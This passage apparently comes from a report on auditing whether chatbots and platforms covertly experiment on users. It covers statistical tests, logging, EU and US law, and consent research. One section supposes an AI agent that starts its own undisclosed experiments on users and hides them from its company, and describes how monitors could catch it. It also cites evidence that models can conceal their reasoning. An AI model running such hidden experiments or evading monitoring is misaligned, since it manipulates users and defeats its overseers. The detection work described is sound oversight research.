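The test needs a fresh session because, within a single conversation, the model may simply be replying to the account's last answer. The pause gives the app time to process what it has recorded. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a similar one-day wait between giving accounts their interests and recording their feeds. Its accounts skipped irrelevant videos after one or two seconds, because watching longer would have signalled interest and skipping instantly might have looked automated. A companion app may likewise treat a slow or silent exit as a response, so the script also has to specify when and how the account leaves.

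Suppose the coin puts 20 accounts in each group. In the final session, line B appears for 14 of the 20 accounts that rewarded B and for 6 of the 20 that rewarded A. If the app ignored responses, the same 20 accounts would have seen line B however the coin landed. So the auditors can compare the real result with every way to divide the 40 accounts into two groups of 20. The groups differ by at least as much as the real ones, in either direction, in about 2.6% of these divisions. This gives a p-value of about 0.026, so the auditors can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for counts.

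By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, auditors need about 25 accounts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 30%. If the app adapts only slightly, with shares of 55% and 45%, they need 400 per group.

An app that adapts strongly to each user's own responses is much easier to detect, because the auditors' accounts respond far more consistently than people do. Ordinary users return 40% or 42% of the time, but these accounts always return promptly after one line and never after the other. If the app ran Thompson sampling separately for each user and counted next-day returns, it would choose the rewarded line 95% of the time after two trials of each line. An audit with five accounts in each group would then have about a 91% chance of detecting the learning. A result as moderate as 14 against 6 would suggest that the app learns more slowly, or gives one user's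 responses limited weight compared with everyone else's.

Differences in how often accounts visit can produce a misleading result. If the app shows line B more often than line A to everybody, accounts that reward B will return more often, and the app may have a separate rule that gives frequent visitors line B. Auditors can check for this by adding a control group in which each account visits on the same dates as a partner account, whichever line it hears. These accounts visit as often as their partners but don't reward either line. If they also end up with their partners' preferred lines, the cause is how often they visited rather than which line was rewarded.

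Many chatbots write a new goodbye each time, so there may be no fixed lines to count. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) solved a similar problem with AdFisher, a tool that tests how people's behaviour affects the ads Google shows them. AdFisher trains a classifier on part of the data to guess from the ads which group a simulated user belonged to, then tests it on the rest. An auditor could have half the accounts reward goodbyes that contain a question and the other half reward goodbyes that don't, then check whether a classifier can tell from new replies which group an account belongs to. Because the classifier is tested on separate data, the auditor can search for any difference without p-hacking.

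### Why the coin flip supports a causal conclusion

If the auditors chose which line to reward, those who liked line B might also write more warmly, and the app might answer warm messages with line B. The coin flip removes the link between how warmly auditors write and which line they reward, just as random assignment does in an A/B test. If the auditors treated the groups alike except for which line they rewarded, and chance is unlikely to explain the final difference, the remaining explanation is the rewards.

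A permutation test remains valid for deciding whether an effect exists even if the accounts are not independent, because it relies only on the random assignment. Many other statistical tests would be unreliable. Tschantz and colleagues found that simulated users could affect each other. In each of four trials, browsers that ran alone received more varied ads than browsers that ran alongside seven others, with 37 different ads versus 25 in one trial.

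Conditions can also change while an audit is running. Datta and colleagues could run only ten browsers at a time, so they worked in batches, randomly divided each batch into two groups, and compared browsers only within the same batch. In one experiment, every browser visited a dating site, and then half of them removed dating from the interests listed in Google's ad settings. Only the browsers that kept the interest had top ads about dating. The May experiment showed an effect, but a repeat in July was inconclusive.

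Such a result doesn't mean the effect had gone because, as Datta and colleagues say, their method can show that an effect exists but not that there is none. For example, Google might have withheld some targeting because all the browsers shared one internet address. The researchers also could not tell whether Google or its advertisers had caused the differences they found. Similarly, the coin flip can show that the companion app responds to rewards, but not whether an engineer, a training loop or an AI agent is responsible.

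Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, ran a randomised response test on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension from Mozilla, a non-profit organisation, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, the button sent YouTube a "Dislike" for one group, and for others it sent "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. For the control group it sent nothing. Everyone pressed the same button for the same reason, so the groups differed only in the signal YouTube received.

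Ricks and McCrosky judged YouTube's controls ineffective, but their result applies only to those four signals, and YouTube may adapt more to others, such as how long people watch. Similarly, an auditor may not know whether the companion app responds to replies, return visits, session length or purchases. Test accounts that reward a line in several ways at once are more likely to send the signal the app uses. If the test is positive, the auditor can give each group of accounts a different signal, as the YouTube study did, to find out which one matters.

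### When the cause is openly advertised memory

A positive result shows that the app's behaviour depends on the user's earlier responses, but the cause may be a memory feature that the company advertises. Suppose the app keeps past conversations to get to know the user. The model may read that she answered "Sleep well!" with a heart and use the line again. It has adapted to her response, but she might reasonably expect this from an app that promises to remember her.

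If users can switch memory off, the auditors should repeat the test with it off. If the difference persists, the app is keeping information about responses somewhere other than the memory it shows to users. If the difference disappears, the auditors need to compare what the app stores with what the company says it stores. For example, a statement that the app remembers what users say would cover a heart that a user sends, but not a hidden record of how soon she came back.

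The two weeks before the final session provide further evidence. An app that only remembers a stated preference would not be expected to return to a line the user disliked. An app that experiments on her would try both lines, use the rewarded one more and more, and occasionally return to the other. Mosnar and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern on TikTok, which explored more at first in the feeds of accounts that liked videos or followed creators, then concentrated on what had worked. TikTok may not have registered those likes and follows, so this is weak evidence that they caused the change.

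### Pooled learning and the drift in shares

The coin-flip test misses pooled learning because the app applies what it learns to everyone. An account that rewards line A and one that rewards line B both get whichever line currently does best across all users. With 20 accounts rewarding each line, the auditors' responses also roughly cancel out in the pooled data.

The auditors could try to influence the total by having all 40 accounts reward line B. On a service with 2 million conversations a day, this would change the measured gap between the lines by only about 0.002 percentage points on the first day. On the companion app, which has 2,000 a day, it would add about two percentage points, doubling the gap. Auditors of a small app could therefore flip a coin each week to decide which line all their accounts reward, then check whether the app's behaviour changes to match. But they would be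 changing what real users hear and running an undisclosed experiment of their own.

A less intrusive approach is to track how often fresh accounts get each line. Each check needs new accounts because sticky assignment could keep older ones on the line they got first. Suppose line B appears for 15 of 30 fresh accounts early in the audit and for 28 of 30 later. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the run of Thompson sampling on the two closing lines, B's share rose from 50% on the first two days to 94% on day 5, so the auditors could see a change of this size within a week.

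The auditors have shown that B's share rose, but without random assignment this time, they can't conclude that users' responses made it rise. Several other causes can produce the same two snapshots, and more snapshots or a comparison between regions can help separate them.

| Cause | B's share among fresh accounts | If regions start at different times |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit algorithm | Rises gradually, with occasional reversals | Each region starts near an even split and may settle on a different line |
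| A/B test that ends | Stays level, then jumps | Regions may adopt different winners |
| Staged roll-out | Rises in steps to 100% | Every region ends with the same line |
| Ordinary update | Jumps once | The jump usually comes on one date everywhere |
| Personalisation by season or time of day | Rises and falls with the calendar | The share follows local time and holidays |

An A/B test that ends can also be adaptive if the company chose the line because more users returned after seeing it. In that case, staff adapt the app instead of an algorithm, and the auditors see only the final jump.

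Auditors need many accounts to distinguish a gradual rise from a series of steps. With 30 accounts and a true share of 90%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points. To tell a share of 82% on one day from 90% on the next, auditors would need about 300 fresh accounts each day. If they check for drift every day, they also need a sequential test to avoid false alarms.

Comparing regions helps most when their users have different tastes. Suppose the company introduces both lines in Canada in March and in Australia in May. If B's share rises in Canada while Australian users still hear the old goodbye, a single worldwide update can't be the cause, though a country-by-country roll-out could be. But if Australians respond better to line A, and A then takes over there, the company or its algorithm is probably reacting to users. The auditors could survey people in each country beforehand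 to predict which line should take over.

Companies could make this much easier by publishing the dates of their updates. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that researchers could then compare data from before and after each new feature. On the companion app, drift that began on a day with no announced change would be harder to dismiss as an update. The published dates would have to cover small changes to the app's instructions as well as new models.

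### How quickly the window closes

Auditors can observe drift only while the app is still learning. The table shows how long services of different sizes take to collect enough data to detect a two-point difference like the one between lines A and B. The middle column shows how long an even split would typically take to bring the app's estimated probability that line B is better to 95%, and the right-hand column shows how long the full A/B test would take.

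| Conversations a day | 6,500 conversations | 19,200 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.25 days | 10 days |
| 200,000 | 47 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 20 million | 28 seconds | 83 seconds |

When the reward is a return visit the next day, the app also has to wait until then for each result. On the largest service, the auditors would see an even split for two days while the first results came in, and on day 3 almost everyone would get line B. The drift would be a single jump, without the intermediate shares that distinguish a bandit algorithm from an ordinary update. If the reward were an answer to the goodbye, which arrives within minutes, the experiment could be over before the auditors opened their second batch of accounts.

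In practice, the window is often longer. Meta compared each version of its characters for seven days, and experimenters have good reason to wait at least a week for novelty to wear off. Large services also look for smaller improvements. A service with 20 million conversations a day takes 3.25 days to detect a difference of 0.02 points, which is as long as the companion app takes to detect a difference of two points.

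Auditors usually don't know when an experiment will begin, so they have to start collecting data before it does. Thirty new accounts a day add up to 900 a month, and some services will recognise and block them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* covers 15 days of daily sessions with the same accounts, which is a good design for studying how a feed adapts to its user. To detect pooled learning, auditors would have to add new accounts every day, because an old account's feed reflects both its own history and changes that affect everyone.

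### Inferring what the learner believes

If the app does seem to be learning, the auditors may want to know how much better it estimates line B to be. They can see some of its choices but not the responses of its other users. Working out rewards from a learner's choices is called the inverse bandit problem. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defined it for a robot that watches a person discover what she likes. Later methods appear in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022), *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) and *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026).

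| Method | What the observer must see | What the observer must know | What it can recover | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Every choice | The learner's strategy | An estimate of each arm's reward | Simulated bandits with four arms |
| Guo and colleagues | One complete sequence of choices | The algorithm, and ideally its settings | True rewards up to a constant added to all of them, or gaps up to a common scale if the settings are unknown | Simulations, some based on battery and gene data |
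| Hüyük and colleagues | Choices and the context of each | A general model of how beliefs change | How much weight the learner gave each feature over time | US liver-transplant records and simulated learners |
| Petriconi and colleagues | Choices, with estimates of how likely each one was | The broad type of algorithm and its initial uncertainty | The gaps the learner believes in, while it still explores | Simulations |

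An observer who assumes that a learner has finished learning can draw worse conclusions than one who ignores its choices. Chan and colleagues estimated rewards from a simulated learner's first five choices and scored the estimates so that zero meant no better than having no data. For a learner using Thompson sampling, the estimate scored 0.02 when the observer knew the strategy, but −0.23 when the observer assumed that the learner already knew the best arm and made only occasional mistakes. An auditor who saw line A three times on the first day could similarly mistake exploration for a preference.

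Some strategies are far more revealing. If a learner repeats an arm after a success and switches after a failure, each choice reveals the result of the previous trial. The estimate for this learner scored 0.95.

Guo and colleagues use the moment when a learner gives up on an arm. One algorithm they study, successive elimination, tries all the arms equally often and drops one when its average is clearly lower than the best. The larger the gap, the sooner this happens. If the algorithm plans for T choices in total and drops an arm after n trials of each, the estimated gap is

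Δ = 2√(2 ln T / n)

Suppose the companion app used this very cautious rule and planned for a year of traffic, or 730,000 conversations. If line A disappeared after 270 days, each line would have had 270,000 trials, and the formula would give a gap of two percentage points. An outsider could make this estimate from the app's daily traffic and the date line A disappeared, but only if they knew that the app used this algorithm with these settings.

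Without the settings, the auditor could still compare gaps. If the app had also tested a line C and dropped it after a quarter as many trials of each line, C's gap would be about twice as large as A's. The auditor couldn't work out the return rates themselves from the choices alone, because the algorithm would behave the same way if every rate were ten points higher.

More exploration makes the estimates more accurate. Guo and colleagues proved that the error can't generally shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tries the inferior arm. They also describe a learner that reveals almost nothing because it explores for a fixed period and then commits to the arm with the better average. A fixed-length A/B test works this way, so an auditor who watched every assignment would learn which arm won but not by how much.

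Hüyük and colleagues developed a method for studying choices that depend on context. They applied it to records of American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020, in which doctors matched each organ with a patient. The method estimated how much weight doctors gave to eight features. Two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, became much more important in the 2000s. This fits the introduction of a scoring system in 2002 that relies heavily on both. The method had no information about that system.

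The real weights are unknown, so this agreement with history is only indirect evidence. In simulations, where the researchers knew the right answer, the method's average error for a learner using Thompson sampling was 0.178, compared with 0.395 for assuming that all features always mattered equally. Hüyük and colleagues say the method describes how someone is effectively behaving and does not identify their real intentions. An auditor could use it to investigate whether a companion app increasingly bases its goodbyes on a user's age or loneliness. But the app may use information the auditor can't see, and the method could then attribute that information's influence to a visible trait.

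Petriconi and colleagues try to recover what the learner currently believes, which may be wrong. Thompson sampling makes this possible because it chooses each arm as often as it believes the arm is best. With only two lines and roughly normal uncertainty, the believed gap is

Δ = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is line B's share of the traffic, s is the standard error of the difference between the lines, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. On day 3 of the Thompson sampling run, p is 82%, which corresponds to 0.92 standard errors. With 1,000 results per line, s is 2.2 percentage points, so the believed gap is two points. If chance had put line A ahead on the first day, the same calculation would show that the app wrongly believed A was better.

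This works only while the app uses both lines regularly. With 30 accounts on day 3, the margin of error on B's share is about 14 points, so the believed gap could be from about 1 to 3.8 points. On day 10, B's share is 98%, and more than half the time all 30 accounts would get line B. The estimated share would then be 100%, and the formula would give an infinite gap. Petriconi and colleagues therefore exclude choices made when either arm's probability was too low.

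They tested the method on simulated learners that made 20,000 choices among four arms and updated only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. Between updates, the probability of choosing each arm stays fixed, so the observer can estimate it by counting how often the learner picks that arm. A companion app that updates once a night would also have fixed probabilities during the day, but auditors would see perhaps 30 of the 2,000 choices it makes that day, whereas the simulated observer saw every choice.

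None of these papers tested its method on a deployed chatbot. The field is also small. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) names only the work of Hüyük and colleagues as directly addressing the inverse problem, although Chan and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had already published theirs. All the methods assume a fixed set of options, so if a model words its goodbye differently every time, the auditor must first sort the replies into types.

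The auditors could estimate the gap perfectly and still not know what the app is optimized to increase. They might find that it rates line B two points above line A without knowing whether those points stand for return visits, replies or subscriptions. If the app learns from each user separately, they can find out by having different groups of accounts send different signals. If a large service pools what it learns across users, they would have to see the data the company records.

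## What internal records show, and who may see them

Outside audits of the companion app can't reveal what it is optimized to increase. Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that no audit based only on a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its developers' intentions or internal practices. They add that auditors often don't need access to everything. For the companion app, five kinds of record would settle most cases, and none of them includes the model's weights.

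| Record | What the company would save | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment log | The account, the time, the variant assigned and the variant actually sent | Whether two users heard different lines because of a test |
| Probabilities | The chance that each variant had at the moment of choice | Whether traffic was moving towards one variant |
| Model and prompt versions | The version of the weights and the full instructions behind each reply | Whether an update or a staged roll-out explains a change |
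| Reward definition | The formula, its weights and the date of every change | What the system was trying to raise |
| Agent's memory | Every entry, including deleted ones, with its time and source | Whether an agent noted how people responded to it |

The probabilities are easy to neglect because the app works without saving them. But they show, for instance, why 5% of users still hear line A months after a test. The logged probability of line A will have changed as results came in if the system is exploring, but will have stayed at 5% if those users are a lasting comparison group.

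They also correct misleading totals. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, line B did better every day but looked worse over the week, because it got 10% of the traffic on weekdays and 50% at weekends, when fewer people return. With the probabilities, an analyst can estimate how each line would have done if every user had heard it:

estimated return rate = (1/n) × Σ (r / p)

Here n is the total number of conversations that week, and the sum covers only those that ended with the line being evaluated. For each of them, r is 1 if the user returned and 0 if not, and p is the logged probability of that line. A return after line B counts ten times on a weekday and twice on a weekend. The estimates are 39.1% for line B and 37.1% for line A, and the difference equals the true gap of two points.

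### Finding an experiment that nobody ordered

If the company ordered the test, its staff can simply look it up. If an AI agent started trying things on users by itself, there will be no entry in the assignment log, and the company has to look for behaviour that its records fail to explain. Its null hypothesis is

P(y | x, v, a, t) = P(y | x, v)

where y is the reply, x is the conversation so far, v is everything the company knowingly varied, a is the account and t is the date. An outside auditor has to test something similar with 30 accounts, but the company has 2,000 conversations a day.

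Suppose an agent that can't run code asks a personal question in 32% of its goodbyes on even dates and 28% on odd dates. After ten days of each, the difference would be almost nine standard errors from zero. The company would first have to think of counting these questions, and if it searches through hundreds of features, it should confirm any discovery on new data. An agent that used random numbers instead of dates would not leave this pattern, but it would have to request the numbers from somewhere, and a log of the programs it ran would include the request.

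The company can also replay saved conversations without involving any user. It sends a conversation to the same model 100 times with the agent's notes and 100 times without them. If the agent asks a personal question in 60 of its goodbyes with the notes and in 30 without them, the difference is more than four standard errors. This indicates that the notes change the agent's behaviour, but harmless notes, such as the name of the user's sister, could also do that, so someone still has to read them.

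Companies that run many experiments already test for sample ratio mismatch, which can expose interference with an existing experiment. Larsen and colleagues describe these tests as a necessary check on automated experiment platforms. They compare the number of users in each group with the number that the assignment rule should have produced. If the companion app splits 20,000 users evenly, each line should reach about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 71. A count of 10,300 for line A would be more than four standard deviations too high. The usual cause is a fault, such as a crash that loses some users' records, but an agent that ignored its assigned line would have the same effect.

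With a bandit algorithm the expected split changes every day, so the company needs the logged probabilities again:

z = (N − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

N is the number of users who heard line B, and the sums run over all conversations. In the first five days of the Thompson sampling run, line B should reach 7,320 users, with a standard deviation of 40. A count of 7,200 would give a z of −3, which chance alone would rarely produce. But if the agent swapped as many users from A to B as from B to A, the totals would not change. To find the swaps, the company would have to compare the line it assigned each user with the line it sent, so the log should contain both.

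Larsen and colleagues also recommend A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version and should therefore respond alike. These tests help find faults in the platform, but they are poor at detecting an agent's private experiment because the groups will still match if the agent tries different wordings on people in both.

The agent's memory offers more direct evidence. Memory is meant to hold facts about a user, such as that she has a dog called Max. But a note that she stayed longer after the agent asked about her sister records both what the agent did and how she responded, and an agent needs such records to learn what works on her. Another language model could search for these notes. Suppose the app writes 5,000 notes a day, of which five are of this kind, and the searching model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 54 notes a day, few enough for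 one person to read, and four or five of them would be real.

The search would fail if the agent wrote vaguely, or if it kept an ordinary dated chat history and worked out the lesson afresh each time. A comparison group avoids this problem because it measures how memory affects behaviour, whatever the notes contain. The company could serve a random 10% of users with an agent that can recall facts they have told it but has no record of how anyone responded to its earlier messages. If personal questions become more common in the agent's goodbyes to other users but not to this group, the agent is probably learning from responses. With 1,400 conversations a week in the comparison group and 12,600 outside it, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.6 percentage points in one week.

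This check would miss a training loop, because the loop stores what it learns in the weights that both groups share. To detect one, the company has to keep some users on an older model, as Meta does for a week with each new version of its characters. Either check would itself be an experiment on the company's users.

When an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, the company can have another model read that too, and may find an explicit plan to test people. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that no experiment is running.

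### Evaluators inside the AI companies

All these checks depend on the company wanting to know the results. The earlier AISI report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Experiments on users begin only after release, so an outsider looking for one in the records needs access to a running product.

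Some outsiders now work inside the largest AI companies. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI followed with its own announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

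These people are better placed than any outside auditor to find an experiment that a model started by itself, but they may not look for one. METR's pilot covered the risks from agents that the companies use internally, not how products affect customers, and an evaluator whose agreed scope excludes product tests may never open an assignment log.

The evaluators would also be at the wrong company to investigate the companion app. If a small company runs the app on a model rented from OpenAI, OpenAI holds the weights, but the small company holds the closing lines, the assignments, the reward and the agent's notes, and no evaluator works there.

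### What European law opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to such records. Under Article 40, "vetted" researchers can apply through a national regulator for a very large platform's internal data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and their preamble lists A/B test results among the data that researchers might request. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a platform designs and tests its algorithms.

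Article 40 mostly doesn't cover chatbots. It applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Under the Act, an online platform is a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A companion app holds private conversations, so it would fall outside the definition even if it had enough users.

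A chatbot that searches the web has a better chance of qualifying because it could count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, and the European Commission began assessing whether to designate it. Researchers could also argue that Meta's AI characters are part of Instagram, which is already a designated platform.

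Even on a designated platform, the Digital Services Act's ban on targeting advertisements at minors by profiling them covers only what the Act defines as advertising. That definition includes only promotion that someone pays the platform for, so it leaves out influencers' paid posts. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired simulated teenagers with simulated adults who had the same interests, and recorded 7,095 TikTok videos over ten days. The formal advertisements that the teenagers saw showed no sign of profiling, but TikTok matched influencers' paid posts to the teenagers' interests far more closely than it matched formal advertisements to the adults'. The study used only three pairs of accounts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

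The EU's AI Act takes another approach and bans certain techniques outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

1. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

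The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it could apply to a technique that emerged from a training loop without anyone choosing it. However, a company could argue that nothing in the loop was "purposefully" manipulative.

A guilt-inducing goodbye might meet the first two conditions. One more evening of conversation would be hard to describe as significant harm, except perhaps for someone who had become dependent on the app. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but lawyers could dispute whether loneliness is a social situation.

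In such a dispute, the company's own experiment would be evidence. Suppose a log shows that line B raised return visits, and a survey shows that those users were less glad they had stayed. Together, these records would help prove both the effect and the company's knowledge of it, which gives a company some reason not to run the survey.

### What American law leaves out

The Common Rule, the US policy on research with human subjects, did not bind Facebook in its experiment on users' emotions. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. If a company pays for its own test and only wants to learn which goodbye message brings its users back, the test meets neither condition, so the rule does not require ethics committee review or consent. Maryland extends the federal rules to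 all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it, and the law professor James Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that this covered the Facebook experiment. But Maryland uses the federal definition of research, so its law may not cover an unpublished product test.

The DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in 2019, would have closed much of this gap. Sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but Congress has never passed it. The bill would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. It would also have required them to set up independent review boards and tell users, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to raise engagement. The companion app has far too few users for the bill to have covered it.

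New York has gone further than Congress, but only on prices. Since November 2025 it has required sellers to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to certain prices. Under *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025), the attorney general must first send an offender a cease-and-desist letter. If the seller continues, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, and the state need not prove that anyone was harmed.

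The law requires the notice only when a seller uses personal data, and a randomised test seems not to need any. If an algorithm set each shopper's price by coin toss, the seller would not have to disclose it. Sticky assignment is less certain. The law defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, which includes an account number. A seller that sets prices by hashing account numbers is therefore arguably using personal data, even though the result is as random as a coin toss.

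Retailers have challenged the law as a violation of free speech. A federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025. MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025) reports that the National Retail Federation appealed. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief defending the law in February 2026.

A later ruling is less encouraging for regulators. On 29 September 2026, another federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law against landlords who follow rent-setting software. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the software's recommended rents as commercial speech, so the state must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. The judge said it was a close call. Requiring a notice is a lighter burden than forbidding a recommendation, so the disclosure law may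 survive even if other laws fail. But a law restricting which goodbyes a chatbot may test would probably meet the same objection, since a goodbye is more obviously speech than a recommended rent is.

### Whether people have to agree

The DETOUR Act would have let a large service send line B to every user without asking, but not to half of them to test whether it works better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) think people's intuitions go wrong in the same way. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, they report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Some participants judged a decision to give everyone policy A, some judged a decision to give everyone policy B, and others judged an experiment that randomly assigned people to A or B. The topics ranged from health care to the design of self-driving cars. Participants often rated the experiment less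 appropriate than either policy alone, and relevant professionals did so as much as anyone else.

No single explanation accounted for the result. Some participants seemed to believe that a policy needs consent if it applies to half the population but not if it applies to everyone. Others seemed to assume that experts already know what works, so a test is unnecessary. The effect persisted even when every option gave people unequal treatment at random, so unequal treatment was not the whole reason.

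In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) came to a different conclusion about companies. Across six studies, people accepted a corporate experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when the experiment involved deception and no consent. Heck, Meyer and others replied later that year with five studies in which each of 1,955 participants judged both the policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of testing policies they approved of. The effect is therefore hard to dismiss as an accident of comparing different groups of people, though it may be weaker for companies than for hospitals.

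Neither side would call it irrational to object to a closing line that relies on guilt. Critics of undisclosed tests on mood, belief or price go further, arguing that these tests are fundamentally different from comparing two hospital posters. Their argument differs somewhat for each of the three subjects.

When an experiment targets people's moods or beliefs, the secrecy is part of what it does to them. A user can discount a goodbye if she knows it is meant to make her feel guilty. The Reddit users whom the Zurich accounts addressed had no way to discount an invented life story, because they thought a person had lived it. Asking whether they would have accepted this treatment as an open policy for everybody makes little sense, since it would hardly have worked if they had known about it.

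A price experiment itself creates the unequal prices that people dislike. A shopper may accept eggs at $3.99 for everyone, or at $4.79 for everyone, and still resent paying 80 cents more than the person next to her. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, describes a survey of 2,240 American adults in which 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason. This is an ordinary view about fair prices, and people can hold it without any confusion about experiments, though Meyer and colleagues could say that it is the very intuition they are criticising.

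Meyer's argument for experimenting without consent is also harder to apply to AI systems, because it starts from two policies that someone has reviewed and found acceptable. In online reinforcement learning, the model produces its own variants, and the company may learn what they were only after users have received them, as Cursor did when monitoring showed that its assistant had begun to avoid edits. An operator who wants to rely on Meyer's argument would have to restrict the system to variants that it would be willing to give to all users and tell them about.

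### What changed when people found out

The Zurich experiment became public in April 2025, after it had ended. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit then banned the accounts and said it was sending legal demands to the university and the researchers. It also reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results formally, though a draft was already public.

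Before the study began, the university's ethics committee had called it exceptionally challenging and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Afterwards the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. Reddit promised to get better at detecting inauthentic accounts, which would make it harder for outsiders to run covert studies but would not limit Reddit's own tests.

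The researchers had also published some of their prompts. One asked a model to infer a user's age, ethnicity and politics from past posts, and told it that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The users had given no such consent. Readers of the comments could not have discovered this instruction. A saved prompt can therefore be evidence of how an experimenter dealt with an obstacle, as well as of what the system did.

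Instacart ended retailers' price tests within two weeks. It had offered them since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), and declined to say how many customers they had affected. It still allows tests of discounts, so an experiment can result in one shopper paying more than another for the same item.

The publicity also led officials to ask for the records that the investigators had lacked. Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document “Price Experiments”* reports that in January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded documents on Instacart's pricing experiments and its disclosure screens. The demand also covered its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, including Costco and Coca-Cola. Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026) adds that the attorney general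 thought Instacart might have broken the disclosure law. Consumer Reports quotes the attorney general's complaint that Instacart's disclosure was "buried on a page only accessible by clicking on fine print text".

By November 2026, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle had restricted a related practice called surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to decide what to charge someone. New York's state legislature passed its own bill in June, but as of 12 November the governor had not decided whether to sign it, according to Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation*. That day, the New York City Council passed a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction and sent it to the mayor.

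*NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes a case that the council cited, in which Target's app showed a television at $499 to shoppers inside a store and $599 to shoppers in its car park. Target's prices were personalised, but Instacart's tests appear to have been random, so bans on pricing that uses personal data might not have covered the tests that prompted much of the outcry. The city's bill also lets retailers use people's shopping history to offer them different discounts.

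Federal policy has the same emphasis. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to act against companies that set individual prices from consumer data without adequate disclosure, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The FTC (2026) took comments until 25 September. It defines personalised pricing as using personal data to charge what a company believes an individual is willing to spend, so prices assigned at random fall outside the definition. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) notes that the commission admits Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

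The FTC has broader power to demand information than to forbid practices. It can order companies to provide information for a general study, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law, and can ask a court to enforce the orders. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Target and Walmart, to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. James reports that each company has 45 days to answer and that the commission has set no public timetable for releasing what it learns.
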